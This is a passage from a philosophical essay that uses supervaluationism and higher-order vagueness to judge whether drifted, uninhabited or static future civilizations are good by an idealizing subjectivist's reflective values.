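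What the degrees mean depends on the judge's metaethics. Iacona and Iaquinto offer two interpretations: a degree measures either how true a statement is or how reasonable it is to accept it. The second suits someone who thinks some values are independent of all attitudes and treats the procedures as evidence about them. An idealizing subjectivist has no hidden fact to estimate, so they would have to accept that a future can be good to degree ¾. This is hard to understand except as the weighted share of procedures that judge the future good. Iacona and Iaquinto leave open whether truth has degrees.

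A statement has degree 1 under every choice of positive weights if and only if it is supertrue. A judge can therefore establish that A is determinately good and B is determinately bad without defending any weights. But to say that D is good to degree ¾, the judge must first explain why p3 should have a weight of exactly ¼.

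## Verdicts on civilizations whose values have drifted

The lineage civilization is one guess about where value drift could lead. Writers on the long-term future have also imagined descendants who keep growing without any conscious experience, descendants who have reflected for so long that we can't understand their goals, and a world that stopped its values from changing.

### Growth with nobody there

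Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could gradually remove consciousness from a civilization. Uploads copy themselves, and engineers learn to isolate individual mental abilities and sell them as modules. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic, and later rents modules for language and even for decisions about its own life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. The modules may eventually form a society far more intricate than anything that exists now but with no conscious beings in it, which Bostrom describes as, in a sense, uninhabited.

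He asks whether we would favour such a world on reflection, and his examples suggest we would not. We value corporations and states only for what they do for people, and most of us would value an alien system as complex as a brain only if we thought it could be conscious. If this attitude survived every admissible procedure, the uninhabited society would score zero under each of them. It would be determinately neither good nor bad, and no better or worse than an empty future.

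A procedure like p1, which leads the judge to value complexity even if no one experiences it, would block that verdict. Carlsmith knows people who already lean this way. Their views are close to illusionism, which holds that consciousness as we normally conceive of it is an illusion, and they care much less than Yudkowsky does about tying moral importance to consciousness. He calls this a fringe view, but if legitimate reflection could lead the judge to it, it is indeterminate whether the uninhabited society is good.

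Bostrom's main complaint is that growth of this kind uses up space, sunlight and matter that "eudaemonic" agents, who have kept consciousness and activities they enjoy for their own sake, would have put to better use. That comparison can be determinate even if p1 is admissible. Suppose the alternative is a civilization of happy, conscious people that is also slightly more intricate than the uninhabited one. Then p1 ranks it higher for its intricacy, and the other procedures can rank it higher for its happiness. But the outsourcers win the competition because they are more efficient, so they would probably build more of whatever counts as valuable under p1. In that case p1 ranks their civilization higher, and it is indeterminate which civilization is better.

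Much of the published disagreement about such futures concerns facts. In a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that joyful minds are rare, so any particular process of selection or training is unlikely to produce them. Hanson (2025) replies in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that joy is probably common, and that their argument would condemn any descendants whom selection had changed, including biological ones. A full description of the future would settle who in it feels joy, and two judges who now disagree might then give the same verdict.

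Some of the disagreement would remain. In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith suggests that a world of unlimited competition might at least not be monotonous, because its inhabitants would keep adopting new strategies, as species do in an ecosystem. They would also still fight wars. He compares the likely verdict to people's views of nature today, which some dislike and others consider a mix of good and bad. A procedure like p3, which leads the judge to value change and discovery, might approve of a conscious, varied and violent civilization that p4, which emphasizes security, condemns.

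An audience member asked whether such a world might contain valuable things that nobody would now think to list. Carlsmith answered that people who refined their concepts far enough might come to connect their values more closely with evolution, and therefore with power, though he called this "a very particular way of precisifying your values." If this way were admissible for a given judge, it could prevent even a bleak growth civilization from being determinately bad. Whether it is admissible depends on the steps that lead to it. Most judges would agree to study how evolution shaped their idea of goodness, but far fewer would agree to a treatment that made them admire whatever spreads.

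### Descendants we cannot follow

Now suppose our descendants did reflect. They spent a million years arguing, experimenting cautiously on their own minds and correcting each other's mistakes, and they now devote whole galaxies to a purpose as opaque to us as galaxy Joe's mirrored machines. Forethought thinks that even if there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or alien. It compares persuading people of that view to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

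The priest could still have a determinate verdict on our privacy laws. He has no concept of the internet, but he presumably knows what it is like for a rival to overhear something he said in confidence. A patient teacher could start there, and perhaps every good way of teaching him would end with his approval. Carlsmith describes a similar hope about Aristotle, who defended slavery. If we could explain to him why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much our values would horrify the ancient Greeks on reflection. We can't ask the Greeks, though their answer would be useful because ours is the only civilization of distant descendants that anyone has observed.

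Disagreement between short and long idealization procedures is the most likely obstacle to a verdict here. After a short procedure, the judge still resembles their present self and can evaluate only the parts of the future that they understand. If those parts contain no conscious life, the judge may score the future at zero or slightly below. A long procedure may give the judge the descendants' concepts and, with them, enthusiasm for the descendants' purpose. If the procedures disagree in this way, it is indeterminate whether the future is good.

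The verdict could be determinate if the parts that the judge can understand were good enough on their own. Suppose the descendants lead long, happy lives among friends and use only their surplus resources for the mysterious project. The short procedures then give a positive score because of the happy lives, and the long ones raise the score further because of the project. The future is determinately good provided no admissible procedure leads the judge to find the project so repugnant that it outweighs everything else.

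A verdict can also be indeterminate when we understand a civilization's goal perfectly well. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, meaning a future could lose nearly all its worth by lacking one ingredient. Without boredom, for example, our descendants might replay one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people, including friends of his, accept value systems that would allow this. Suppose one of the judge's procedures leads to Yudkowsky's view and scores the endless replay at zero, while the rest lead to the friends' view and give it a positive score. Then it is indeterminate whether this future is good, but determinate that it is not bad, because no procedure ranks it below the empty future.

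### A world that stopped changing

People who fear drift might try to stop it. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, digital error correction could preserve a set of values for millions or even billions of years with hardly any risk of copying mistakes. Bostrom concludes that keeping dangerous variants from ever arising might require a completely static society, with no enhancement, individual experiments or social reorganization. He finds such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* says Hanson has a related fear, that a civilization that took this course might not settle other stars within the next billion years.

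A world that froze present-day values would closely match the judge's starting attitudes, but the verdict depends on the judge's idealized values, so the world need not be determinately good. Forethought notes that factory farms now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. If people froze present practices along with present values, the slaughter would continue for as long as the world lasted. If every admissible procedure led the judge to give animals' suffering great weight, the frozen world could be determinately bad, even if the judge would have voted for it before idealization.

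If its founders removed the cruelty first and froze only comfort and security, the result would be close to future D, the static world that only p3 condemned. The disagreement would then be about whether stagnation is bad in itself. Much of the fear of freezing values is a fear of freezing the wrong ones. People who object only for that reason should not object to a static world whose values all the procedures endorse. Those who think exploration is part of a good life would still object, and if legitimate reflection could make the judge one of them, the verdict on even the kindest static world may be indeterminate.

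### A thousand generations

Values usually drift gradually, though people can notice the change within one lifetime. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson remarks that by the time people are old, the culture around them has changed, apparently even in its deepest values.

Suppose, then, that the lineage civilization develops over 1,000 generations, each of which gives slightly less time than the last to anything that doesn't help its lineage to grow. The judge lives now, in generation 0, and has four admissible procedures. They differ about which generation is the first bad one:

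- Under r1 it is generation 120, the first in which nobody helps the weak without expecting a return.
- Under r2 it is generation 250, when the last art that isn't advertising disappears.
- Under r3 it is generation 400, when people drop their friends as soon as the friendship stops paying.
- Under r4 it is generation 600, when most people's lives contain more misery than anything else.

Each procedure leads the judge to count every generation before its threshold as good and the rest as bad. Generations 1 to 119 are therefore determinately good, and generations 600 to 1,000 are determinately bad. For the 480 generations in between, it is indeterminate whether they are good. It is supertrue that some generation was the first bad one, though no generation determinately was. Even complete historical records would not narrow this range, because the procedures already agree on all the facts.

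This structure explains why drift can seem harmless to the people living through it. Any two consecutive generations, such as 249 and 250, lead nearly the same lives, so each generation can truthfully say that it has changed very little. But the claim that one generation's drift never turns a good civilization into a bad one is superfalse.

The judge can still make determinate comparisons inside the indeterminate stretch. If every procedure counts each step as a small loss, generation 300 is determinately better than generation 301, and the whole series has a determinate order from best to worst. This requires the procedures to agree on the direction of change as well as on where it ends. If r3 instead led the judge to welcome the first 200 generations of drift because people were wasting less, comparisons among those 200 would become indeterminate, but the verdicts of good and bad would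 not change.

Leaving the judging to descendants we approve of isn't safe, because approval doesn't carry down the series. Suppose generation 119, the last that is determinately good relative to us, judges its own descendants by the same pattern and so approves of the next 119 generations. It hands the task to generation 238, which hands it to generation 357, and so on. The fifth handover reaches generation 714, which is determinately bad by our standards, even though each generation that handed over the task determinately approved of its successor.

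### The descendants' opinion of themselves

Generation 714 would disagree with this verdict. On reflection, its people might well conclude that they live as people should. Does their endorsement add anything to the set of admissible procedures?

Carlsmith gives a reason to think it counts for little that we are glad the Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Almost anyone is glad that the process that created them did not produce agents with different reflective values instead. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. For the same reason, our gladness is no evidence about whether the Greeks should be glad. He thinks the better question is whether the Greeks would approve on reflection.

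The definitions support him. When the people of generation 714 reflect, they start from their own attitudes rather than the judge's, so their conclusions show what is good relative to them. Adding those conclusions to P would replace one judge with several. Enlarging the set can also only remove determinate verdicts, and this change would remove important ones. If each generation's approval of itself counted, no generation that approved of itself could be determinately bad, not even the future full of suffering-maximizers.

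The descendants' opinion can still legitimately affect the verdict, for instance if they have thought of good arguments. A procedure can let the judge hear those arguments, as Aristotle hears the case against slavery, and the judge may be persuaded. Such a procedure still starts from the judge's attitudes and has to meet the usual standards for admissibility.

Reflection may also lead the judge to give some weight to whether people approve of their own way of life. Suppose this happens under r1 and moves its first bad generation from 120 to 180. Generations up to 179 are then determinately good. The same change in r2, from 250 to 310, would not alter any determinate verdict, because r2 was neither the strictest procedure nor the most lenient.

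Having humanity as a whole, past and future, do the judging is less fair than it sounds, though someone might propose it because leaving the judging to generation 0 seems parochial. If each generation is 1 per cent larger than the one before, about 63 per cent of all the people in the series belong to its last 100 generations. A procedure that started by pooling everyone's attitudes equally would therefore start mostly from the attitudes that had become common by then, which would give the values that spread furthest the most influence over the verdict on whether their spread was good.

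Generation 714 is determinately bad relative to the judge, but it may be determinately good relative to its own members. An idealizing subjectivist can accept both verdicts without claiming that generation 0 has authority over anyone.

### Can drift count as reflection?

A defender of the descendants could make the bolder proposal that drift may itself be a very long reflection procedure. Like a single person's reflection, it starts from our attitudes and ends in a set of values, but it involves far more people, experience and time.

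The way values drift makes this hard to accept. In the simplest case, nobody changes their mind. People with one set of values have more children, or make more copies of themselves, than people with another, and after enough generations the second group is gone. This would happen whether or not the second group would have accepted the first group's values on reflection. As Bostrom points out, if a plague killed every mammal, that would show that the pathogens were fitter, but not that the outcome was good.

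Values can also change within a lifetime for reasons that have little to do with their merits. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, describes Hanson's view that farming led people to adopt farmers' values, and that growing wealth has since let them return partway to foragers' values. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had endorsed polygamy. Under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but the pressure would have worked even if the arguments against polygamy had been bad.

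Selection may even favour people who reflect less. Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a competitive strategy that involves a great deal of suffering. Agents who thought about the suffering might give the strategy up, so agents who never think about it have the advantage, even if they are making a mistake by their own standards. Such a process fails to track what people would conclude on reflection, and in some cases it removes the people who would have reached that conclusion.

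The outcome may sometimes be attractive. Forethought considers the possibility that altruists will save more and have more children than people who care mainly about the present, and so eventually own most of the wealth. But it points out that this kind of selection would favor patient people whatever their goals, including selfish people and followers of misguided ideologies. If kindness spread because kind people saved more, the judge might have good reason to be pleased, but that reason would come from the judge's own reflection on kindness.

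One reply in defense of drift is that selection also produced our starting attitudes. Evolutionary debunking arguments use such origins to challenge our moral beliefs, and according to Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, these arguments give us reason to revise human values drastically. If being a product of selection disqualifies the values of generation 1,000, it seems to disqualify ours as well. But a judge has to start with some attitudes, wherever they came from, and the admissibility requirement applies to the procedures that change them. A judge who finds a debunking argument convincing can give up some of these attitudes, and that would count as reflection.

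The other reply is that reflection may resemble drift. If the result of an admissible procedure can depend on the order in which someone reads their books, it may seem unfair to reject drift for being accidental. The supervaluationist handles accidents by admitting all the legitimate routes. Selection is a different problem because it pushes people towards whatever spreads, and comparing the routes would not cancel out a push that they all share.

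Some historical change consists partly of reflection. According to Forethought, much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came from groups speaking up for themselves, through persuasion as well as protests and strikes. A judge can consider only the arguments and experiences that contributed to the drift, leaving out the pressures and replacements, and ask which of these steps their present self would accept. Changes in taste do not need this scrutiny. In Lantz's piece, the researcher Katja Grace says she enjoys broccoli and would not mind enjoying another food instead, as long as she kept the underlying value of having food she enjoys.

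The choice makes a large difference to the 1,000 generations. The table shows what happens if the judge admits a fifth procedure alongside r1 to r4.

| Fifth procedure | Determinately good | Indeterminate | Determinately bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–119 | 120–599 | 600–1,000 |
| The whole drift, if generation 1,000 approves of every generation | 1–119 | 120–1,000 | none |
| The whole drift, if generation 1,000 finds the first 299 generations worse than nothing | none | 1–1,000 | none |
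| Only the arguments and experiences, with the first bad generation at 450 | 1–119 | 120–599 | 600–1,000 |
| Only the arguments and experiences, with the first bad generation at 700 | 1–119 | 120–699 | 700–1,000 |

Admitting the whole drift removes every verdict of "bad". It also removes every verdict of "good" if the last generation despises its idle ancestors. The filtered version can still change the judge's verdict on a hundred generations, as the last row shows, but only through what the judge accepts as reflection.

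### Neutral, mediocre and unknown

People who can't say whether a strange future is good may mean several different things, and only one of them is indeterminacy.

A future is definitely *neutral* if it scores zero under every procedure. The uninhabited society is neutral in this sense if all the procedures require consciousness for value.

A *mediocre* future is one that every procedure ranks above the empty future but far below what was possible. Bostrom imagines eudaemonic agents who survive for ever without declining in number, while mindless competitors take over a growing share of the universe. He calls this a disaster because of the lost opportunity. But the future is still determinately good if the eudaemonic agents lead good lives and no procedure counts the competitors' existence as very bad. Forethought also measures the future against the best achievable one. William MacAskill,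 who writes for Forethought, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be, and now says 5 to 10 per cent. An estimate that low is compatible with a future that everyone would prefer to nothing.

Bostrom's other main scenario, in which conscious workers do nothing but intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure, is harder to classify. He says it would be radically impoverished, which might make it mediocre. It would be determinately bad if every procedure led the judge to think such lives worse than no life at all. If the procedures disagreed about whether dull lives are worth living, it would be indeterminate whether the scenario is good.

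The value of a future is *unknown* if there is an answer that the judge has not found. The judge may lack facts, such as whether the modules are conscious, or may not know where reflection would lead. Almost everyone is ignorant in the second way, because nobody has come close to carrying out an ideal reflection procedure. The thresholds of 120, 250, 400 and 600 are stipulated, and a real judge could only roughly guess their own. Real people's hesitation over a strange future is therefore weak evidence that its value is indeterminate. To conclude that it is, they would need some reason to think that different legitimate ways of reflecting would lead them to different answers, as when they already find both sides compelling and no further fact seems likely to help.

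### Silence about strange futures

The supervaluationist approach may seem to fail in the cases where people wanted help. People can condemn a galaxy of torture chambers without a theory. The hard cases are uninhabited societies and societies with incomprehensible purposes, and the approach often implies that it is indeterminate whether these are good.

A verdict is indeterminate when the procedures disagree about something that the future contains in large amounts or lacks altogether. Strangeness alone is not enough, since Future A, with its strange arts, was determinately good, and so were the descendants who combined a mysterious project with happy lives. The verdict on the static world was indeterminate, even though it is the most familiar of these futures. Very distant futures are more likely to make the procedures disagree in this way, but not all of them will.

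Much is still settled when a verdict is indeterminate. Generation 300 is better than generation 301 if every procedure counts the drift as a loss. It is also settled that the endless replay of one perfect experience is not bad. A judge who can't call the uninhabited society good or bad may still find it determinately better than future B, which contains miserable labour.

Other theories give more verdicts, but the extra ones depend on a choice that their proponents have to defend. A judge who relied on r1 alone would say that the civilization became bad in generation 120, and one who relied on r4 alone would say generation 600. These answers disagree about 480 generations of people, though each sounds more helpful than "indeterminate". If r1 and r4 are equally legitimate ways for the same judge to reflect, the extra precision comes entirely from ignoring one of them.

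Part of the objection still holds. If the procedures diverged further, the indeterminate stretch might cover 900 generations instead of 480, and a judge would learn very little about whether our distant descendants will live well. Nobody can rule this out in advance, because how far one person's legitimate reflections diverge is a question about that person's psychology, which has not yet been studied in enough depth.

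## When it is indeterminate which procedures are admissible

The definitions of "determinately good" and "determinately bad" treat P, the set of admissible procedures, as if somebody could list its members. But some judges would hesitate over the egoist novel, and Carlsmith is unsure about the later centuries of his ghost civilization. This leads to a worry about the whole approach:

1. Whether a future is determinately good depends on which procedures are admissible.
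2. "Admissible" has borderline cases.
3. Some futures are good according to every clearly admissible procedure but not according to a borderline one.
4. So for some futures it is indeterminate whether they are determinately good.

The conclusion describes *higher-order indeterminacy*, which is indeterminacy about whether something is determinate. Vague words seem to have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night. Nobody can say exactly when twilight begins, so "borderline" itself seems to have borderline cases.

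Suppose that p1 to p4 are clearly admissible, but the judge is unsure about p7, a procedure of radical cognitive enhancement. Under p7, the judge's mind grows over many centuries until, like galaxy Joe, it works with concepts that no present human could follow. Every stage supplies true information, which is a reason to admit p7. But the judge's present self can't understand the later stages and so can't really accept them, which is a reason to exclude it. Future A, with its strange but flourishing descendants, scores between 3 and 8 under p1 to p4 but −1 under p7. Future B, the world of miserable labour, scores −5 under p7 and is negative under all the others.

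As with the bliss-machine procedure, p5, whether p7 is included affects the verdict on A but not on B. If p7 is a borderline case of "admissible", there may be no answer to whether it belongs in P, and so A's status is unsettled too. Even then, A can't be determinately bad while p1 to p4 belong to P. The unconscious culture (C) and the static world (D) are indeterminate with or without p7, so the dispute about p7 affects only one of the four futures.

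### Standards that accept other standards

To describe the problem exactly, we can replace the single set P with a range of *standards*. A standard is one way of making "admissible" precise, so each standard *s* admits a definite set of procedures, Pₛ. Standards also differ about which other standards are reasonable. Say that *s* *accepts* *t* if someone who uses *s* should regard *t* as an acceptable way to draw the boundary. Every standard accepts itself. Then:

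- "*x* is determinately good" is true at *s* if *v*ₚ(*x*) > 0 for every *p* in Pₛ.
- If S already contains "determinately", then "determinately S" is true at *s* if S is true at every standard that *s* accepts.

So the innermost "determinately" compares procedures, and each further one compares standards.

This is a simplified version of a construction by Fine. He starts with one complete sharpening of a language. Because it may be vague which sharpenings are admissible, he then chooses a set of sharpenings that contains it, then a set of such sets, and so on. On his account, whatever is determinately so is so, but something can be determinately so without being determinately determinately so. If "admissible" were precise, there would be only one standard, and a second "determinately" would add nothing.

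Adding a second "determinately" can strengthen a claim because acceptance need not carry over from one standard to the next. A judge may accept a standard slightly looser than their own but reject a third, looser still, that is acceptable under the second.

Here is a simple case. Suppose we can measure how far a procedure takes the judge from their present self, and we number the standards …, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Standard *n* admits every procedure up to distance 10 + *n*. It accepts itself and its immediate neighbours, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1. Now take a future that every procedure rates as good, except for one dissenter at distance 13. Writing D for "determinately", we get:

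| Standard | Admits up to distance | D good | DD good | DDD good | DDDD good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | 11 | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | 12 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | 13 | false | false | false | false |

The top row works like this:

1. Standard 0 admits no procedure beyond distance 10, so there is no dissent and the future is determinately good.
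2. Standard 0 accepts standard 1, which reaches distance 11. There is still no dissent, so a second "determinately" is correct.
3. Standard 1 accepts standard 2, which reaches distance 12, so a third is correct as well.
4. Standard 2 accepts standard 3, which reaches distance 13 and admits the dissenter, so a fourth is not.

If the nearest dissenter is at a whole-number distance *d*, a judge at standard *n* can correctly write "determinately" *d* − 10 − *n* times. For example, if the nearest dissenter is at distance 40, a judge at standard 0 can write it 30 times. The number of times therefore measures how much the judge could loosen the standard before losing the verdict.

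*Tolerance and higher-order vagueness* (Pagin, 2017) applies a similar idea to ordinary vague words. It treats "definitely" as an intensifier, which shifts the range of things a word applies to along a scale. In the chain of standards, each further "determinately" requires agreement over one more unit of distance.

The single scale is the least realistic part of the model. One procedure might differ greatly from the judge by making everything vivid and another by making the judge detached, and there may be no answer to which differs more. The definitions still work without a single scale, though. If procedures can differ from the judge in several ways, the standards form a network instead of a line, and what matters is still how many steps separate the judge's standard from one that admits a dissenter.

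### What survives every iteration

If the chain has no upper limit, enough iterations will include any procedure at a finite distance. A verdict then survives every iteration only if all of these procedures yield it. Presumably a sufficiently drastic rewiring of the brain could make the judge approve of anything, and such a rewiring is a large but finite distance from the present self, so even "B is bad" would not survive.

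If there is a loosest acceptable standard, much more can survive. Suppose it is standard 2. No standard then admits a procedure at distance 13, so the future in the table stays determinately good however often we add the word. (A limit doesn't require a last standard. If each loosening were half the size of the one before, successive standards would reach 10, 11, 11.5, 11.75 and so on, but never 12.)

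The thousand generations of the lineage civilization give an idea of how quickly verdicts can shrink. Let standard 0 give the same verdicts as r1 to r4 did, and suppose that each looser standard admits procedures that would condemn the civilization five generations earlier, and others that would go on approving of it for ten generations longer. At standard 0 the verdicts are:

| Times "determinately" occurs | Good | Bad |
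|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–119 | 600–1,000 |
| 4 | 1–104 | 630–1,000 |
| 25 | none | 840–1,000 |
| 42 | none | none |

With no limit, no verdicts remain by the 42nd iteration. If standard 4 is the loosest acceptable one, no more verdicts are lost after five iterations, and generations 1 to 99 are still judged good and 640 to 1,000 still judged bad.

There seems to be a limit to which procedures could count as admissible. Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, argues that the way people use "bald" rules out counting a man with no hair as not bald. No series of small changes in how we draw the line, each acceptable from the last, will reach a precisification on which he is not bald. A knock on the head seems similarly ruled out as a way of thinking things over. Somebody who counted it as one would have misunderstood what reflection is, rather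 than used a slightly loose standard of it.

But if there is a limit, there is also a sharp line, and supervaluation was supposed to free the judge from having to believe in sharp lines. In the example, generation 99 is good through every iteration and generation 100 is not.

### Vagueness all the way up

Fine sees two ways to respond. One is to count a statement as true only if it is true on every sharpening that is even arguably admissible, so that every doubtful case becomes a clear borderline case. The other is to say that the set of admissible sharpenings is intrinsically vague. The *metalanguage*, the language in which we state the theory, would then be vague too, and so would any language in which we described the metalanguage. Fine finds no natural place to stop. Keefe (2000), who defends a supervaluationism that keeps almost all of standard logic, also relies on a hierarchy of metalanguages.

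The cautious option is to count p7 if it has any claim to be admissible. A then loses its verdict, and B keeps its own. This option is simple to follow, but it requires an exact list of the procedures that have any such claim, which nobody has.

On the other option, the numbers in the chain are artefacts of the model, and "determinately good" is exactly as vague as "admissible". Explaining one vague term by another can still be informative if their vagueness varies together. David Lewis gave this reply to a similar complaint about his account of counterfactuals ("if it had rained, the match would have stopped"), which explained them by the similarity of possible worlds, itself a vague notion. Here, if p7 is the only disputed procedure, then A is determinately good if and only if p7 is inadmissible, wherever we draw the boundary. The judge learns which question A's status depends on, even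 if that question has no determinate answer.

I think this is the most natural reply for futures. Fine also remarks that people's intuitions about vagueness fail after the second or third order, because they see blurred boundaries but do not see clear boundaries to the blur. A 25th iteration can matter in a proof, but no judge can grasp it intuitively.

### Fara's argument

A vague metalanguage may still be inconsistent. *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (Fara 2003) examines principles that seem to express what it is for a word to lack sharp boundaries. For a series of futures, each only slightly worse than the one before, the *gap principle* for "good" is that if a future is determinately good, the next one is not determinately not good. Anyone who thinks that "determinately good" also lacks a sharp boundary will want a gap principle for that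 phrase, then another for "determinately determinately good", and so on.

Four futures are enough to produce a contradiction. Suppose that F1 is good, that F4 is not, and that we may put "determinately" in front of any statement we have established.

1. F4 is not good, so it is determinately not good.
2. By the gap principle for "good", F3 is not determinately good. So F3 is determinately not determinately good.
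3. By the gap principle for "determinately good", F2 is not DD good. So F2 is determinately not DD good.
4. By the gap principle for "DD good", F1 is not DDD good.
5. But F1 is good, and adding "determinately" three times makes it DDD good.

A series of a thousand generations needs 999 gap principles instead of three, but the argument is the same.

The argument relies heavily on the permission to add "determinately". Fara notes that people read the word in different ways, for example as "it is known that", "it would not be misleading to assert that" or "it is true that". The permission is most tempting on the last reading, which gappy supervaluationists accept because they identify truth with supertruth. Resolute supervaluationists, who separate truth from determinate truth, can reject step 5.

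Cobreros shows how a gappy supervaluationist can also refuse the step from a statement to its "determinately" version. On his account, a statement counts as true at a point if it holds at every point which that point accepts, and an argument is valid if it preserves truth in this sense. The step then fails in the chain. Suppose a future's nearest dissenter is at distance 12. The future is determinately good at standards −1, 0 and 1, which are all the standards that 0 accepts, so "determinately good" counts as true at 0. But "determinately determinately good" is false at standard 1, because standard 1 accepts standard 2, where the dissenter comes in. It therefore doesn't count as true at 0. Still, nobody at standard 0 may say "this future is good, but not determinately good", because that remains contradictory.

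Fara's argument requires a new future to act as a buffer at each level, and a finite row runs out of them. Cobreros points out that the row runs out only if every borderline case is determinately borderline. Otherwise, one future can be a buffer at several levels. He constructs a consistent model of a four-member row in which all the gap principles that Fara's argument uses are true, and the first member stays tall and the last stays not tall at every level.

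Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, prefer to keep the permission and give up the gap principles, because it seems odd to assert something and refuse to assert it determinately. They can't call the gap principles false, since that would imply that there is a last determinately good future and a first determinately bad one with no borderline cases between them. So they distinguish rejecting a claim from asserting its negation. On their view, a judge refuses to say of any particular pair of neighbouring futures that the line falls between them, but doesn't assert that it falls nowhere.

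They also want to block a stronger paradox from Elia Zardini, which doesn't need the permission, so they let the range of relevant precisifications vary with the sentence. As a result, if something is not definitely both red and pale, we can't infer that it is either not definitely red or not definitely pale. That might be tolerable for colours, but letting the range vary for futures would mean that the procedures relevant to "this world is free" could differ from those relevant to "this world is free and happy". It is hard to see why a judge's legitimate ways of reflecting should depend on which sentence is being judged. Cobreros's answer suits futures better because it keeps one set of procedures at each standard.

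### Doubts about higher orders

Others think the hierarchy is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics cite as evidence that ordinary speakers never mention borderline borderline cases. Defenders answer that speakers avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "know", because the result is confusing, even though it is meaningful.

Wright makes the most detailed attack on higher-order vagueness in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*. He targets the "buffering view", on which borderline cases are a third kind that separates the clear cases on either side. On this view, the borders of the third kind must also be vague, so they require further buffers, and so on for ever. Michael Dummett famously motivated the view by arguing that if we introduced the word "eminence" for whatever is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain, the border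 between hills and eminences would also be vague.

Wright asks how Dummett could know this without trying it. Wright's own explanation is that people who meet a borderline case are failing to apply either of the two concepts they have, rather than applying a third. If asked to use a new word for just those cases, they don't know where to use it, because they never had a settled idea of what the cases have in common. Calling something borderline is roughly a report of how people react to it, so it makes little sense to look for a blurred boundary between hills, which are part of the landscape, and cases that make people hesitate.

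He also argues that the hierarchy leads back to paradox. A statement is *absolutely* true if it stays true however many times we put "determinately" in front of it. Whatever is absolutely true is then absolutely absolutely true, which restores the step that Cobreros rejected in Fara's argument. If there is absolutely no sharp boundary to what is absolutely good, the contradiction returns. The limited chain avoids the contradiction only because it has a sharp boundary between generations 99 and 100.

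Wright also thinks we don't need a hierarchy to describe smooth change. Suppose Johnny grows from five feet to six. We can describe him first as exactly five feet tall, then as five feet give or take an inch, then as exactly five feet one, and so on. These descriptions are all precise, and no two neighbouring ones conflict.

Wright's diagnosis applies only partly to futures. In this approach, "indeterminate" means that admissible procedures disagree, not that people hesitate. The unconscious culture, C, would be indeterminate even if the judge felt no hesitation, because p1 and p2 disagree about it. But the diagnosis does suit the judge's hesitation over p7. Perhaps no procedures are half-admissible, and the judge simply can't decide whether p7 is admissible. The approach would then have one level of indeterminacy, from disagreement among procedures, and some open questions about what belongs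 in P, so it would not need the chain.

In *Higher-order Vagueness, Radical Unclarity, and Absolute Agnosticism*, Bobzien keeps higher-order vagueness but gives a different account of it. On this theory, a case is borderline if its status is radically unclear to competent, rational and informed speakers. The unclarity is radical because it is also unclear whether the case is unclear, so there are no clear borderline cases. Speakers should be completely agnostic about a borderline case and not say that the word applies, that it doesn't, or even that the case has some third status.

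A judge who followed Bobzien would say nothing about A's status, because p7's status is radically unclear. They would therefore not draw the conclusion that opened this section, that it is indeterminate whether A is determinately good. This is a modest and attractive position on p7, but it can't replace the whole approach. C is a clear case of indeterminacy, since two clearly admissible procedures disagree about it. And although the theory is compatible with a hidden answer about p7, an idealizing subjectivist would have trouble explaining what could make that answer correct if the judge's attitudes don't.

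### Resting heart rates

Each of these replies began as a theory of words like "tall" and "bald". Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* offers a closer model for idealized values. A person's resting heart rate is the rate at which their heart would beat if they were resting, and they have one even while running on a treadmill. But their heart would beat at slightly different rates if they rested by lying down in a cool room or by sitting up in a warm one. Medical guidelines define resting more exactly, but never with complete precision. Mahtani thinks it is better to say that people have a resting heart rate and that it is vague what it is than to conclude that nobody has one. It is still clearly above 20 beats per minute and below 200.

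A person's idealized values are the values they would have if they reflected well, much as their resting heart rate is the rate their heart would have if they were resting. There are many ways to reflect, and "reflecting well" is vague in roughly the way that "resting" is. But people still use resting heart rates despite borderline cases of rest. So neither the dependence on a hypothetical condition nor the vagueness of that condition is a special problem for supervaluationists about the future.

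The two cases do differ when people disagree. If two doctors classify light dozing after a cup of coffee differently, they can pick a convention and carry on, since neither has anything at stake. People who disagree about the bliss machine or p7 usually can't do that. One thinks enhancement would finally let the judge see what matters, and the other thinks it would destroy the judge and replace them with a stranger. Their dispute is partly about values, and it can persist even when they agree about every fact and use the word "admissible" the same way.

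This doesn't ruin the parallel, because many vague words involve values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses borderline cases of drunk driving. Hrafn Asgeirsson grants that a judge can't tell any better than other people whether such a case *is* drunk driving. But someone who knows what the legislature wanted may be better placed to say whether the law *should count* it as drunk driving. Likewise, the question of whether p7 already falls under "admissible" may have no answer, but whether to count it as admissible may still be worth arguing about.

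In the legal case, though, we can appeal to something outside the word itself, the purposes of the legislature. An idealizing subjectivist deciding whether to count p7 can appeal only to the judge's attitudes. If the judge's present attitudes don't settle the question, the obvious next step is to ask what the judge would think after reflecting properly, but that requires a procedure, which somebody can question in turn.

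### Who checks the procedure?

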